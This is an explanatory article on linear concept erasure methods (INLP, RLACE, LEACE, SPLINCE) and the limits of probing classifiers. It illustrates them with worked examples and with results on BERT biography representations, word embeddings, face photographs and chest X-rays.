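# Linear concept erasure and what it shows about probes: RLACE, LEACE and their limits

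## What is linear concept erasure, and why do researchers who train probes use it?

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the vectors of numbers inside a neural network so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property from them. The property might be the gender of the person a text describes, or whether a word is a noun. People who work on fairness use these methods to keep gender or race out of automated hiring or lending decisions. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks use probes to detect what information a network carries, and erasure to test whether the network uses that information.

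### Reading gender from a biography

The first layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and each later layer turns the previous layer's vector into a new one. The vector at a given layer is the network's representation of the input. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes one vector for every word of a text and one for a special marker at the start. Researchers who want a single vector for the whole text often use the marker's, which has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT.

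In 2019 De-Arteaga and colleagues published nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The main task is to predict the profession. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) ran the biographies through BERT and trained a linear classifier on the resulting vectors. The classifier predicted the profession correctly 79.1% of the time. Gender is the concept here, meaning a labelled property of the input that somebody wants to detect or remove.

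To detect it, researchers train a probe, a second small classifier that takes the same vector and predicts gender instead of profession. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the vector x by a weight from w, adds the results and a constant b, and guesses one gender if the total, w·x + b, is positive and the other if it is negative. On the biographies, a linear probe predicts gender correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender.

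Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave probes their name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained the probes separately from the network so that measuring a layer could not change it. Such a probe tests only whether information about some factor is present at a given layer.

### Decodable is not the same as used

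A probe is separate from the network it studies, so it leaves the network unchanged, but this separation also limits what the probe can show. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, points out that the network's own task plays no part once the probe has its vectors. The probe's accuracy depends on what is in the vectors, not on what the later layers do with them.

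BERT's representations of the biographies unsurprisingly encode gender, because BERT learned by filling in missing words, and it is hard to choose between "he" and "she" without keeping track of gender. The profession classifier was trained later and has its own weights. It may use gender, making "nurse" a more likely prediction for a woman's biography, or it may ignore gender. The probe scores 99.3% in either case, so its score doesn't show whether the classifier uses gender.

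Experiments support the worry. Belinkov describes work with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained networks on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still predict it from the representations afterwards. Hewitt and Liang found in 2019 that probes can also do well on labels assigned to words at random, by memorising which word got which label. Linear probes do this less than more flexible ones, which is one reason to prefer them, but even a linear probe that memorises nothing doesn't show whether the network uses the property it predicts.

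### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed to settle that question by intervention. Removing a property that a network needs for its task should make it perform worse, so if performance changes little, the property was probably not contributing much. They called the method amnesic probing because it in effect makes the network forget the property.

They tested BERT's word prediction, erasing grammatical concepts such as part of speech. They erased the concept from the vectors at a given layer, ran the rest of the network on the edited vectors without changing its weights, and compared the predictions with the original ones. They counted how many words BERT still got right and measured how far its probability distribution over words had moved. The same experiment on the biographies would erase gender from BERT's vector, run the existing profession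 classifier on the result, and count the new mistakes.

Linear concept erasure leaves the network's weights unchanged. Adversarial training, an older way to remove information, trains a network on its task while a rival classifier learns to extract the concept from it. This produces a new network, so researchers can't use it to find out what the original one was doing. Elazar and Goldberg also found in 2018 that adversarial training tends to leave some of the information behind.

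A drop in accuracy is still ambiguous, since almost any damage to a representation will hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls:

- **Random directions.** Erasure works by deleting directions from the space of vectors. The experimenter deletes equally many directions chosen at random and measures that drop too. If random deletion does as much harm as erasing the concept, there is no evidence that the network used the concept.
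- **Restoring the true labels.** The erased features might only correlate with the concept, as a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role. So the experimenter attaches the correct label to each edited vector, in the form of 32 extra learned numbers, and retrains the layers that follow. If performance comes back, the missing label is enough to account for the damage. If it does not, the erasure took out something else as well.

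In an invented example, erasing gender lowers profession accuracy from 79% to 70%, deleting the same number of random directions lowers it only to 78%, and restoring the true gender labels brings it back to 79%. This would be good but not conclusive evidence that the classifier used gender. As Elazar and colleagues concede, the later layers could learn during retraining to use the restored labels to make up for unrelated losses.

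The inference rests on two assumptions, which they call completeness and selectivity. Completeness means that the erasure removes the whole concept. If some gender information is left, an unchanged accuracy proves little, since the classifier may still be using it. Selectivity means that the erasure removes nothing else. Otherwise, accuracy may drop because the classifier has lost other information, such as whether the biography mentions a hospital. This second failure is plausible here because gender and profession are correlated in the biographies. Elazar and colleagues were unsure whether networks store properties like part of speech separately enough for one to be removed without affecting the others.

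### Projection, kernel and range

Nearly all linear erasure methods work by projection, which flattens a space onto a smaller part of itself, much as a noon shadow keeps a person's position on the ground and loses their height. The directions that a projection deletes make up its kernel. The subspace in which its outputs lie is its range. To delete a single direction w of length one, the usual recipe measures how far a vector x extends along w and subtracts that much of w:

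x − (w·x)w

Suppose BERT's vector had only two coordinates, one for profession and one for gender. A female surgeon and a male surgeon would have the same profession coordinate but opposite gender coordinates.

| | Original vector | After deleting (0, 1) | After deleting (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, surgeon | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0.96, −0.72) |
| Man, surgeon | (3, −2) | (3, 0) | (2.88, −2.16) |

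Deleting the direction (0, 1) removes gender and leaves profession intact. The projection's kernel is the gender axis and its range is the profession axis, so both surgeons land on the same point. The last column shows the result if the probe's weights are slanted away from the gender axis and the experimenter deletes (0.6, 0.8) instead. The surgeons now have different profession coordinates, and the difference comes entirely from their gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that probes are likely to slant in this way when the concept and the main task are correlated.

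### From one gender direction to hundreds

The first well-known attempt chose the direction more or less by hand. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked with word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. In a popular embedding trained on Google News, the step from "woman" to "man" was roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king" or from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", computed the difference within each pair, and found the principal components of these differences, which are the directions along which they vary most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they treated it as gender. They then subtracted the component along that direction from every word that ought to be neutral. A further step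 made each neutral word equally distant from both words in pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather".

This worked perfectly by Bolukbasi and colleagues' own measure, but *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the measure was too narrow. After the edit, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender lean and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

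That classifier was nonlinear, so its success does not by itself prove that a linear one would have managed. The missing piece came from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. They deleted the difference directions of all ten word pairs from a similar embedding, and a linear classifier still recovered gender lean 80.7% of the time. Their conclusion was that people are bad at guessing where gender sits in a vector, and that it is better to let trained probes find the directions. The resulting method is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

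1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Delete the probe's weight direction from every vector by projection. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so the probe is useless.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors. If it beats guessing the most common label, go back to step 2 with the new probe.
4. When no new probe beats that guess, stop and keep the combined projection.

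Each new probe's direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the deleted directions together span the kernel of the combined projection. The "nullspace" in the method's name is the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the probe's weighted sum is zero. This set is the range of the projection, not its kernel. One round is rarely enough, because many directions each carry part of the signal. On the word embedding, ten rounds reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%, about chance for two genders.

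INLP does well on completeness, at least as measured by linear probes, but poorly on selectivity. With more than two labels, each round deletes about one direction per label, so the total grows quickly. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 264 of BERT's 768 directions to erase 12 coarse parts of speech, and 738 to erase 41 kinds of grammatical dependency, which left little of the representation to experiment on.

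The biographies show a milder form of this side effect. In their 2022 experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues first compressed BERT's vectors to 300 coordinates. After they deleted one INLP direction, a probe still predicted gender with 99.0% accuracy. Deleting 100 directions lowered that to 53.2%, no better than guessing, but profession accuracy also fell from 79.1% to 71.9%, even though they had retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors. Some of that drop may come from losing gender information and the rest from losing a third of the space, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

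Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, traced part of the problem to the kind of probe that INLP usually trains, a support vector machine. The probe's direction depends mainly on the examples nearest the border between the two groups, so a projection along it can leave most of the examples in the two groups separated. On word embeddings, INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to hide gender from linear classifiers, while a single projection along the line between the two groups' averages was enough.

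Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found that removing gender did not explain why INLP improved the embedding's agreement with human judgements of word similarity. INLP had raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489. The single projection removed gender equally well but left the correlation at 0.373, and the improvement appeared when they then added random projections.

The random-directions control is supposed to catch this kind of problem, but it stops working when removing that many directions would ruin the representation regardless of which ones were chosen. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran amnesic probing with INLP on three grammatical concepts. For two of them, deleting random directions did more damage than erasing the concept. INLP is still popular, and they counted 125 papers since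 2024 that cite it without mentioning mean projection or LEACE.

Newer methods, including RLACE and the one in *LEACE* (2023), hide a concept from linear probes while deleting far fewer directions, which avoids much needless damage. But amnesic probing still depends on two assumptions that need to be checked. The first is that gender is gone from the edited vectors when no linear probe can predict it from them. The second is that when the profession classifier does worse on those vectors, the cause is the loss of gender and not of something else removed along with it.

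## How do RLACE and LEACE erase a concept, and what do they guarantee?

INLP needs many rounds because the probe weights that predict gender best are usually not the direction whose removal most reduces the accuracy of gender prediction. RLACE searches for the removal that makes linear probes perform as poorly as possible. LEACE computes such a removal from a formula and changes the vectors as little as possible.

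### RLACE: a game between a probe and a projection

RLACE stands for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues set it up as a game with two opposed players. One player sets the weights w of a linear probe and tries to make its loss small, where the loss is a penalty for predictions that miss the true label. The other player picks a projection P that deletes k directions, and tries to make the loss large. If xₙ is the nth vector, zₙ its concept label and ℓ the loss, the game is

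min over w, max over P: Σ ℓ(zₙ, w·Pxₙ)

The experimenter chooses k, the number of directions to delete, in advance. Ideally, k is the smallest number that prevents accurate linear prediction of the concept, because each extra deletion also removes other information. RLACE uses only orthogonal projections, which move each vector to the nearest point in the projection's range.

When the loss is squared error, as in ordinary regression, the game has an exact solution. Suppose the labels and the vectors both average zero. The best move is to delete a single direction:

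v = Σ zₙxₙ

Each coordinate of v measures how the matching coordinate of the representation covaries with the label, so v is the covariance direction. Once the projection removes it, no weighted sum of the coordinates covaries with the label. The best probe then has zero weights, and its average loss equals the variance of the labels. No projection can push the loss higher, because the player choosing the probe can always set the weights to zero and get that loss.

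With squared error, INLP's first step instead deletes the direction of the best regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹v, where X is the table of all the vectors. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ corrects for correlations among the coordinates, which helps a probe predict but makes this the wrong direction to delete.

Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula for classification, where the usual loss is the logistic loss, so they had to search step by step. This is awkward because a small step from one projection usually gives a matrix that is not a projection and so is outside the permitted set. For example, averaging the projection that deletes the first axis with the one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves the components along both axes, which is not a projection.

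The "relaxed" in the name refers to their way round this, which is to permit the in-between matrices during the search. The enlarged set is the Fantope. It contains the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks space along its own main directions, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to D − k, where D is the number of coordinates. (The paper prints the sum as k, which would be right if k counted the directions kept.) An eigenvalue of 0 deletes a direction, 1 keeps it, and 0.7 shrinks it to 70% of its length. The search then alternates:

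1. Hold P fixed and take gradient steps on w that lower the loss.
2. Hold w fixed and take gradient steps on P that raise the loss.
3. Move P back to the nearest point of the Fantope by subtracting one constant from all its eigenvalues and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. With three coordinates and k = 1, eigenvalues of 1.3, 0.9 and 0.4 become 1, 0.75 and 0.25.
4. After many rounds, replace P with a true projection that deletes the k directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

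These alternating steps are not guaranteed to converge, and in the experiments they did not converge smoothly. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeatedly froze P, trained a new probe to convergence and tested it on held-out data. They stopped once they found a P that made the probe no more accurate than guessing the most common label.

On the BERT biographies, deleting one direction this way cut gender accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, no better than guessing. Profession accuracy barely moved, from 79.1% to 78.9%, whereas deleting 100 directions with INLP had lowered it to 71.9%. The number of directions explains only part of INLP's larger drop. RLACE with 100 deletions still left profession accuracy at 77.3%, so INLP's choice of directions must also have lowered it.

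Ravfogel and colleagues also ran RLACE on the raw pixels of face photographs, where the edit is visible. After they erased "glasses", every face had something like dark glasses on it. To hide a concept from a probe, an edit only has to make examples with and without the concept indistinguishable, which it can do either by adding glasses to every face or by removing them.

### When no linear probe can do better than a constant

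The evidence that RLACE works is that probes trained after the erasure failed. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) instead starts from an exact condition under which every linear probe must fail.

The target is linear guardedness: no linear probe achieves a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess, one that ignores the vector altogether. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of their two losses. Squared error, logistic loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines all qualify. *LEACE* proves that three conditions are equivalent:

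- The vectors linearly guard the concept.
- Every class has the same mean vector. For gender, the average woman's biography and the average man's have identical representations.
- The cross-covariance is zero, meaning that no coordinate of the representation has any covariance with any concept label.

The step from equal means to guardedness takes only a few lines. Take any linear probe with score s(x) = w·x + b and convex loss L, and let μ be the mean that all the classes share. Within the class labelled z,

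average of L(s(x), z) ≥ L(average of s(x), z) = L(w·μ + b, z)

The inequality holds because the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The equality holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The score on the right, w·μ + b, is the same for every class, so the probe's expected loss is at least the loss from always guessing the constant w·μ + b. With several classes, the probe gives one score per class, and the same argument applies.

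Conversely, if the class means differ, a linear predictor can achieve a lower logistic loss than the best constant guess. Starting from that guess, adding a tiny weight in the direction from the negative class's mean to the positive class's mean raises the positive class's average score relative to the other's. For tiny weights, the change in loss depends almost entirely on these averages, so the loss falls.

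Zero cross-covariance restates the condition on the means. Write Zⱼ for a label that is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else. Then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Zⱼ = 1) × (mean of Xᵢ in class j − overall mean of Xᵢ)

and since every class has some members, the left side is zero exactly when the two means agree. An experimenter who wants to rule out every linear probe for gender on BERT's vectors therefore needs to compare only 768 pairs of averages.

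Let Σ_XZ be the cross-covariance matrix, with one column per label. An edit of the form Px + b changes this matrix to PΣ_XZ, so guardedness holds exactly when P maps every column of Σ_XZ to zero. With two labels, every column is parallel to the difference between the two class means, so deleting one direction is enough. With m labels, deleting m − 1 directions is always enough. For the 41 kinds of grammatical dependency, that is at most 40 directions, while INLP deleted 738.

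*LEACE* proved that an earlier method, mean projection, meets this condition. Mean projection removes the direction between two groups' averages, as does RLACE's regression solution when there are two labels.

### The smallest edit

Many projections share the required kernel. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance between original and edited vectors:

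r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the vectors' covariance matrix. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of WΣ_XZ span. If some direction has no variance at all, W has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place. The formula amounts to three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean and multiply by W. The coordinates are now uncorrelated and the data have the same variance in every direction.
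2. **Project.** Delete the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the concept, using an orthogonal projection.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by the inverse of W and add the mean back.

The projection is orthogonal in the whitened space but generally oblique after unwhitening, meaning that it moves points onto its range at a slant instead of perpendicularly. The nearest point on any given line or plane is always the perpendicular one, but guardedness fixes only the kernel and leaves the range open, so an oblique projection can move the data less by using a range that lies closer to it.

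This is because coordinates are correlated. Suppose one coordinate carries gender and also tends to rise with a second coordinate that is uncorrelated with gender. An orthogonal eraser sets the first coordinate to zero, while LEACE sets it to the best linear prediction from the remaining coordinates, which restores part of its original value. A linear probe still can't recover gender, because the prediction uses only coordinates that have no covariance with gender.

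### Three erasers on the same data

A two-coordinate example shows the difference. Two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so on average they differ only in the first coordinate. Across both classes, each coordinate has variance 2, and the covariance between them is 1.

| Eraser | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared edit | Remaining difference between class means |
|---|---|---|---|
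| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | (2, 0) |
| INLP, one step | (0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂) | 1.2 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| INLP, two steps | (0, 0) | 4 | (0, 0) |
| RLACE, regression solution | (0, x₂) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | (0, 0) |

RLACE deletes the covariance direction, (1, 0). This sets x₁ to zero, so the mean squared size of the edit is the average of x₁², which is 2. LEACE has the same kernel but replaces x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. The mean squared size of its edit is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

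If INLP uses a least-squares probe, the probe's weights are proportional to (2, −1). The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but it gets a negative weight because subtracting some of x₂ cancels noise that it shares with x₁. Deleting the direction (2, −1) disables this probe but leaves the class means apart, at (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). A second probe separates the classes along that difference, and deleting this direction too reduces every point to zero.

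INLP's first step and LEACE both project points onto the line through (1, 2). INLP moves each point perpendicular to this line, while LEACE moves it horizontally, parallel to the line between the two class means. As a result, the two means coincide after LEACE but not after INLP's first step.

An even smaller edit is possible if the experimenter knows the true label of every vector to be edited. *LEACE* gives a version that shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. Here that means subtracting (1, 0) from one class and adding it to the other, an edit of size 1. Ordinary LEACE needs labels only during fitting, so it can then edit vectors from unlabelled text.

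### LEACE on the biographies

On BERT's vectors for the biographies, a small edit with LEACE reduced logistic probes to chance at predicting gender, and RLACE came close. LEACE was about 100 times faster because it uses only means and covariances and takes no gradient steps.

Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% after the edit. *LEACE* measures fairness in each profession as the share of women the classifier labels correctly minus the share of men it labels correctly. The root mean square of these gaps across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its proportion of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392.

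Retraining the profession classifier on the edited vectors brought accuracy back up to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction. Ravfogel and colleagues had also retrained their classifier, and RLACE's single deletion lowered their gap only from 0.145 to 0.109. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because guardedness equalises the average scores of all women and all men, whereas this gap compares women and men within one profession.

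### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem covers only linear predictors, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept. It also covers only convex losses, and the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. Suppose each vector has a single coordinate, with two-thirds of the women at 1 and the rest at −2, and two-thirds of the men at −1 and the rest at 2. Both groups average zero, so the coordinate linearly guards gender. Yet guessing "woman" whenever the coordinate is positive is right two-thirds of the time. Minimising logistic loss would not produce that rule, because the remaining third of each group is so far on the wrong side that the best weight is zero.

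The other restriction is that the experimenter estimates the means and covariances from a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that guardedness holds on that sample but not automatically on unseen examples. A fully optimised logistic probe gives every example in the sample the same score, so its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random woman above a random man, must be exactly 0.5. This result confirms only that the experimenter did the arithmetic correctly. A fresh sample will have slightly different means, and biographies from another website could differ more.

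### Using the free choice of range

Even the smallest edit that erases a concept can remove information the main task needs. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording how much harder another becomes to predict. When they first transformed the vectors to separate the unwanted concept from the task, then applied existing erasers, accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 21.9 points on average, with about as much of the concept still recoverable.

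Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, protect the task within the eraser itself. Their method, which they first called SPLICE and later SPLINCE, adds a condition on the range. If Σ_XY is the covariance between the representation and the main-task label, the projection must satisfy

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

so that it removes all covariance with the concept and keeps all covariance with the task. Among the projections that do both, SPLINCE makes the smallest edit. The two demands conflict if the task and the concept covary with the representation along the same direction, since P cannot both delete that direction and keep it.

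In the two-coordinate example, suppose the task's covariance with the representation is (1, 1). SPLINCE then maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which keeps the covariance at (1, 1). LEACE would reduce it to (0.5, 1), and RLACE's regression solution to (0, 1). SPLINCE changes the representation more than LEACE does, with a mean squared edit of 2 rather than 1.5. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than earlier erasers on the biographies and on Winobias, a test of whether a model uses gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to.

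They also prove that if two projections P₁ and P₂ have the same kernel, the choice between them doesn't affect the predictions of a linear classifier retrained without regularisation on the edited vectors. The part of x that P₁ removes lies in the shared kernel, so P₂ removes it too, and P₂x = P₂P₁x. P₂x is therefore a linear function of P₁x, and the same argument works in reverse. Every weighted sum available from one set of vectors is available from the other, so both classifiers are chosen from the same set of predictors, and the best one is the same. In the example, the outputs (0, x₂), (x₂/2, x₂) and (x₂, x₂) all contain the same information, which is the value of x₂.

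The range does matter if the retraining is regularised, meaning that it penalises large weights. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces the score x₂ is 1 on RLACE's output, 0.8 on LEACE's and 0.5 on SPLINCE's. The same penalty therefore suppresses the task signal least after SPLINCE.

The choice of range also matters if nobody retrains the classifier. Suppose an existing classifier outputs "surgeon" whenever x₁ + x₂ is more than 1. For a vector with x₂ = 0.6, the total is 0.6 after RLACE's edit, 0.9 after LEACE's and 1.2 after SPLINCE's, so only SPLINCE's edit leads to "surgeon", although all three guard the concept equally well. Amnesic probing runs the network's later layers with their original weights, so the change in behaviour it measures depends partly on which range the experimenter chose.

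## If no linear probe can find the concept, is it gone?

In the earlier example of a single coordinate x that linearly guards gender, guessing "woman" whenever x is positive was right two-thirds of the time. A nonlinear rule can be right every time. In six biographies from that example, the men are at −1, −1 and 2 and the women are at 1, 1 and −2. The quantity 2x − x³ equals 1, 1 and 4 for the women and −1, −1 and −4 for the men, so its sign gives each person's gender.

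Guardedness doesn't constrain the average of x³ or of any other curved function of the coordinates. Here, the average of x³ is −2 for the women and 2 for the men.

### Nonlinear probes after a linear erasure

Real representations also keep a great deal of nonlinear information about an erased concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested RLACE on GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings. Deleting one direction cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender lean from 100% to almost 50%. Two nonlinear classifiers, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, still scored above 90%. Ravfogel and colleagues advised giving the edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

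In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, Haijun He and colleagues ran a broader test on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". They chose 85 pairs of labels, using one label in each pair as the main task and the other as the concept to erase, and computed the representations with four image networks. After LEACE, linear probes for the concept had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser. On photographs of new people, they averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image network. Small neural network probes averaged between 0.863 and 0.903 on the same photographs.

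If a researcher erases gender halfway through BERT, the remaining nonlinear layers could in principle still find it, as these small networks did. But they may not, because He et al. trained their networks on edited vectors solely to find the concept, whereas BERT's later layers keep the weights they had before the erasure. Still, unchanged performance after LEACE can't rule out that the network used gender.

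### Why linear probes beat chance on new data

The linear probes' small success on new faces has a different cause. The group means in the fitting sample differ slightly from those in the wider population. Haijun He and colleagues estimate the size of this error in whitened coordinates.

Let δ be the true difference between the two groups' means, and δ + ξ the difference in the sample, where ξ is the sampling error. LEACE applies a projection R that deletes the direction of δ + ξ. Since R(δ + ξ) = 0, the true difference that survives is

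Rδ = −Rξ

which consists entirely of sampling error. With n examples, of which a share p have the concept, each coordinate of ξ has a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). If the vectors have d coordinates and the original difference was large compared with the error, the squared length of the surviving difference is about

(d − 1) / (n·p(1 − p))

For BERT's 768 coordinates and 10,000 biographies, half of them women's, this comes to 0.31. If both groups had bell-shaped distributions, a probe that used the exact surviving direction would have an AUROC of about 0.65. With 100,000 biographies, its AUROC would be about 0.55. A real probe does worse because it has to estimate the direction from its own data.

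More data reduces this error but not the nonlinear information. An experimenter can also fit the eraser on the vectors they will edit and study, and the guarantee then holds exactly for those vectors.

### A linear classifier can pass on an erased concept

A linear profession classifier computes each profession's score as a weighted sum of the coordinates of BERT's final vector, but choosing the profession with the highest score is a nonlinear step. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) identifies this as a flaw in the argument that erasing gender from the final vector is safer because only a linear classifier comes after it. Earlier work, including amnesic probing, relied on that argument.

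Suppose that the vectors have two coordinates and fall into four equal clusters. The women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the vectors linearly guard gender. Now take a classifier with four labels and use the position of each cluster as the weights for one label:

| Cluster | Label with the highest score | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Nurse | Woman |
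| (−1, 1) | Surgeon | Man |
| (−1, −1) | Teacher | Woman |
| (1, −1) | Lawyer | Man |

A woman at (1, 1) scores 2 for nurse, 0 for surgeon, −2 for teacher and 0 for lawyer. Everyone gets the label of their own cluster, and a second classifier given only the label can predict gender perfectly.

The problem is smaller with two labels because the prediction depends only on whether one weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such predictions can't leak more about gender than a linear probe could find directly. Their proof covers probes that can output only two fixed probabilities, so the loss depends on the number of mistakes. LEACE does not control that number. In the six-biography example, a classifier that labels everyone with a positive x "nurse" gives that label to two of the three women but only one of the three men.

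They tested this on BERT's vectors for the biographies after erasing gender with RLACE. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked little about gender. To find the worst case with more labels, they trained a classifier together with a second one that predicted gender from the first one's output. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. These labels were learned to reveal gender and did not stand for professions, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary profession classifier would leak as much. But it does mean we can't assume that a linear last layer won't. BERT's word predictor is such a layer, with about 30,000 labels.

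### Gender within a profession

RLACE and LEACE don't equalise women and men within each profession, as the fairness gaps on the biographies suggested. Conditional leakage is information about the concept that remains among examples with the same main-task label. When the task and the concept are associated, a linear erasure can create this leakage where there was none.

Imagine equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, with women making up 20% of the surgeons and 80% of the nurses. Each vector has a profession coordinate x₁, which is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and a gender coordinate x₂, which is 1 for women and −1 for men. The average woman is at (−0.6, 1) and the average man at (0.6, −1). The eraser must delete the direction between these two points, which leaves only one weighted sum, apart from its multiples:

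| | Profession coordinate x₁ | What survives, x₁ + 0.6x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, surgeon | 1 | 1.6 |
| Man, surgeon | 1 | 0.4 |
| Woman, nurse | −1 | −0.4 |
| Man, nurse | −1 | −1.6 |

Women and men now both average zero. But anyone who knows that a person is a surgeon can tell their gender from whether the score is 1.6 or 0.4. This wasn't possible with the original profession coordinate, but the eraser had to mix gender into it to cancel out the fact that most nurses are women.

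*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that no eraser can avoid this while satisfying linear guardedness and keeping a linear task signal. Let X′ be the edited vector, Z the gender label and Y the profession, with Y = 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses. The law of total covariance splits the covariance between X′ and Z into a part within the professions and a part between them:

Cov(X′, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

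Here q is the share of surgeons. For profession y, c_y is the covariance between X′ and gender within that profession, ρ_y is the share of women in it, and μ_y is its mean vector.

Guardedness makes the left side zero. If the professions have different shares of women and still have different mean vectors, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. So in at least one profession, women and men have different average vectors, and a linear probe can use that difference. In the example, the last term is −0.192, and c₀ and c₁ are both 0.192. SPLINCE has the same problem because it is designed to keep the task signal.

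The same mixing makes the profession harder to predict. Male surgeons and female nurses, who make up most of this population, were 2 apart on the profession coordinate, but their surviving scores are only 0.8 apart.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

Haijun He and colleagues measured both effects on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The main task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

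They compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which erases the concept within each task label. All the figures below are AUROCs for new patients. In the last two rows, the probe also receives the diagnosis, and the score comes from comparing only images with the same diagnosis.

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
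| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

Two common checks would have suggested that LEACE had erased the concept. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theorem requires. On all images, the tube detector scored 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, so the vectors seemed to add nothing to the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a small neural network still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.771.

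The linear probe's AUROC of 0.606 reflects both the leakage that the covariance argument predicts and finite-sample error. When the team fitted LEACE on the test images themselves, it fell to 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. The unavoidable linear leakage is therefore real in this case but fairly small, and much less than a neural network can find.

The linear lung classifier's performance dropped more, mainly on treated patients. The chance that it ranked an image of a collapsed lung with a tube above an image with no collapsed lung and no tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For a collapsed lung without a tube, the chance fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. Some of the classifier's original accuracy probably came from detecting the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

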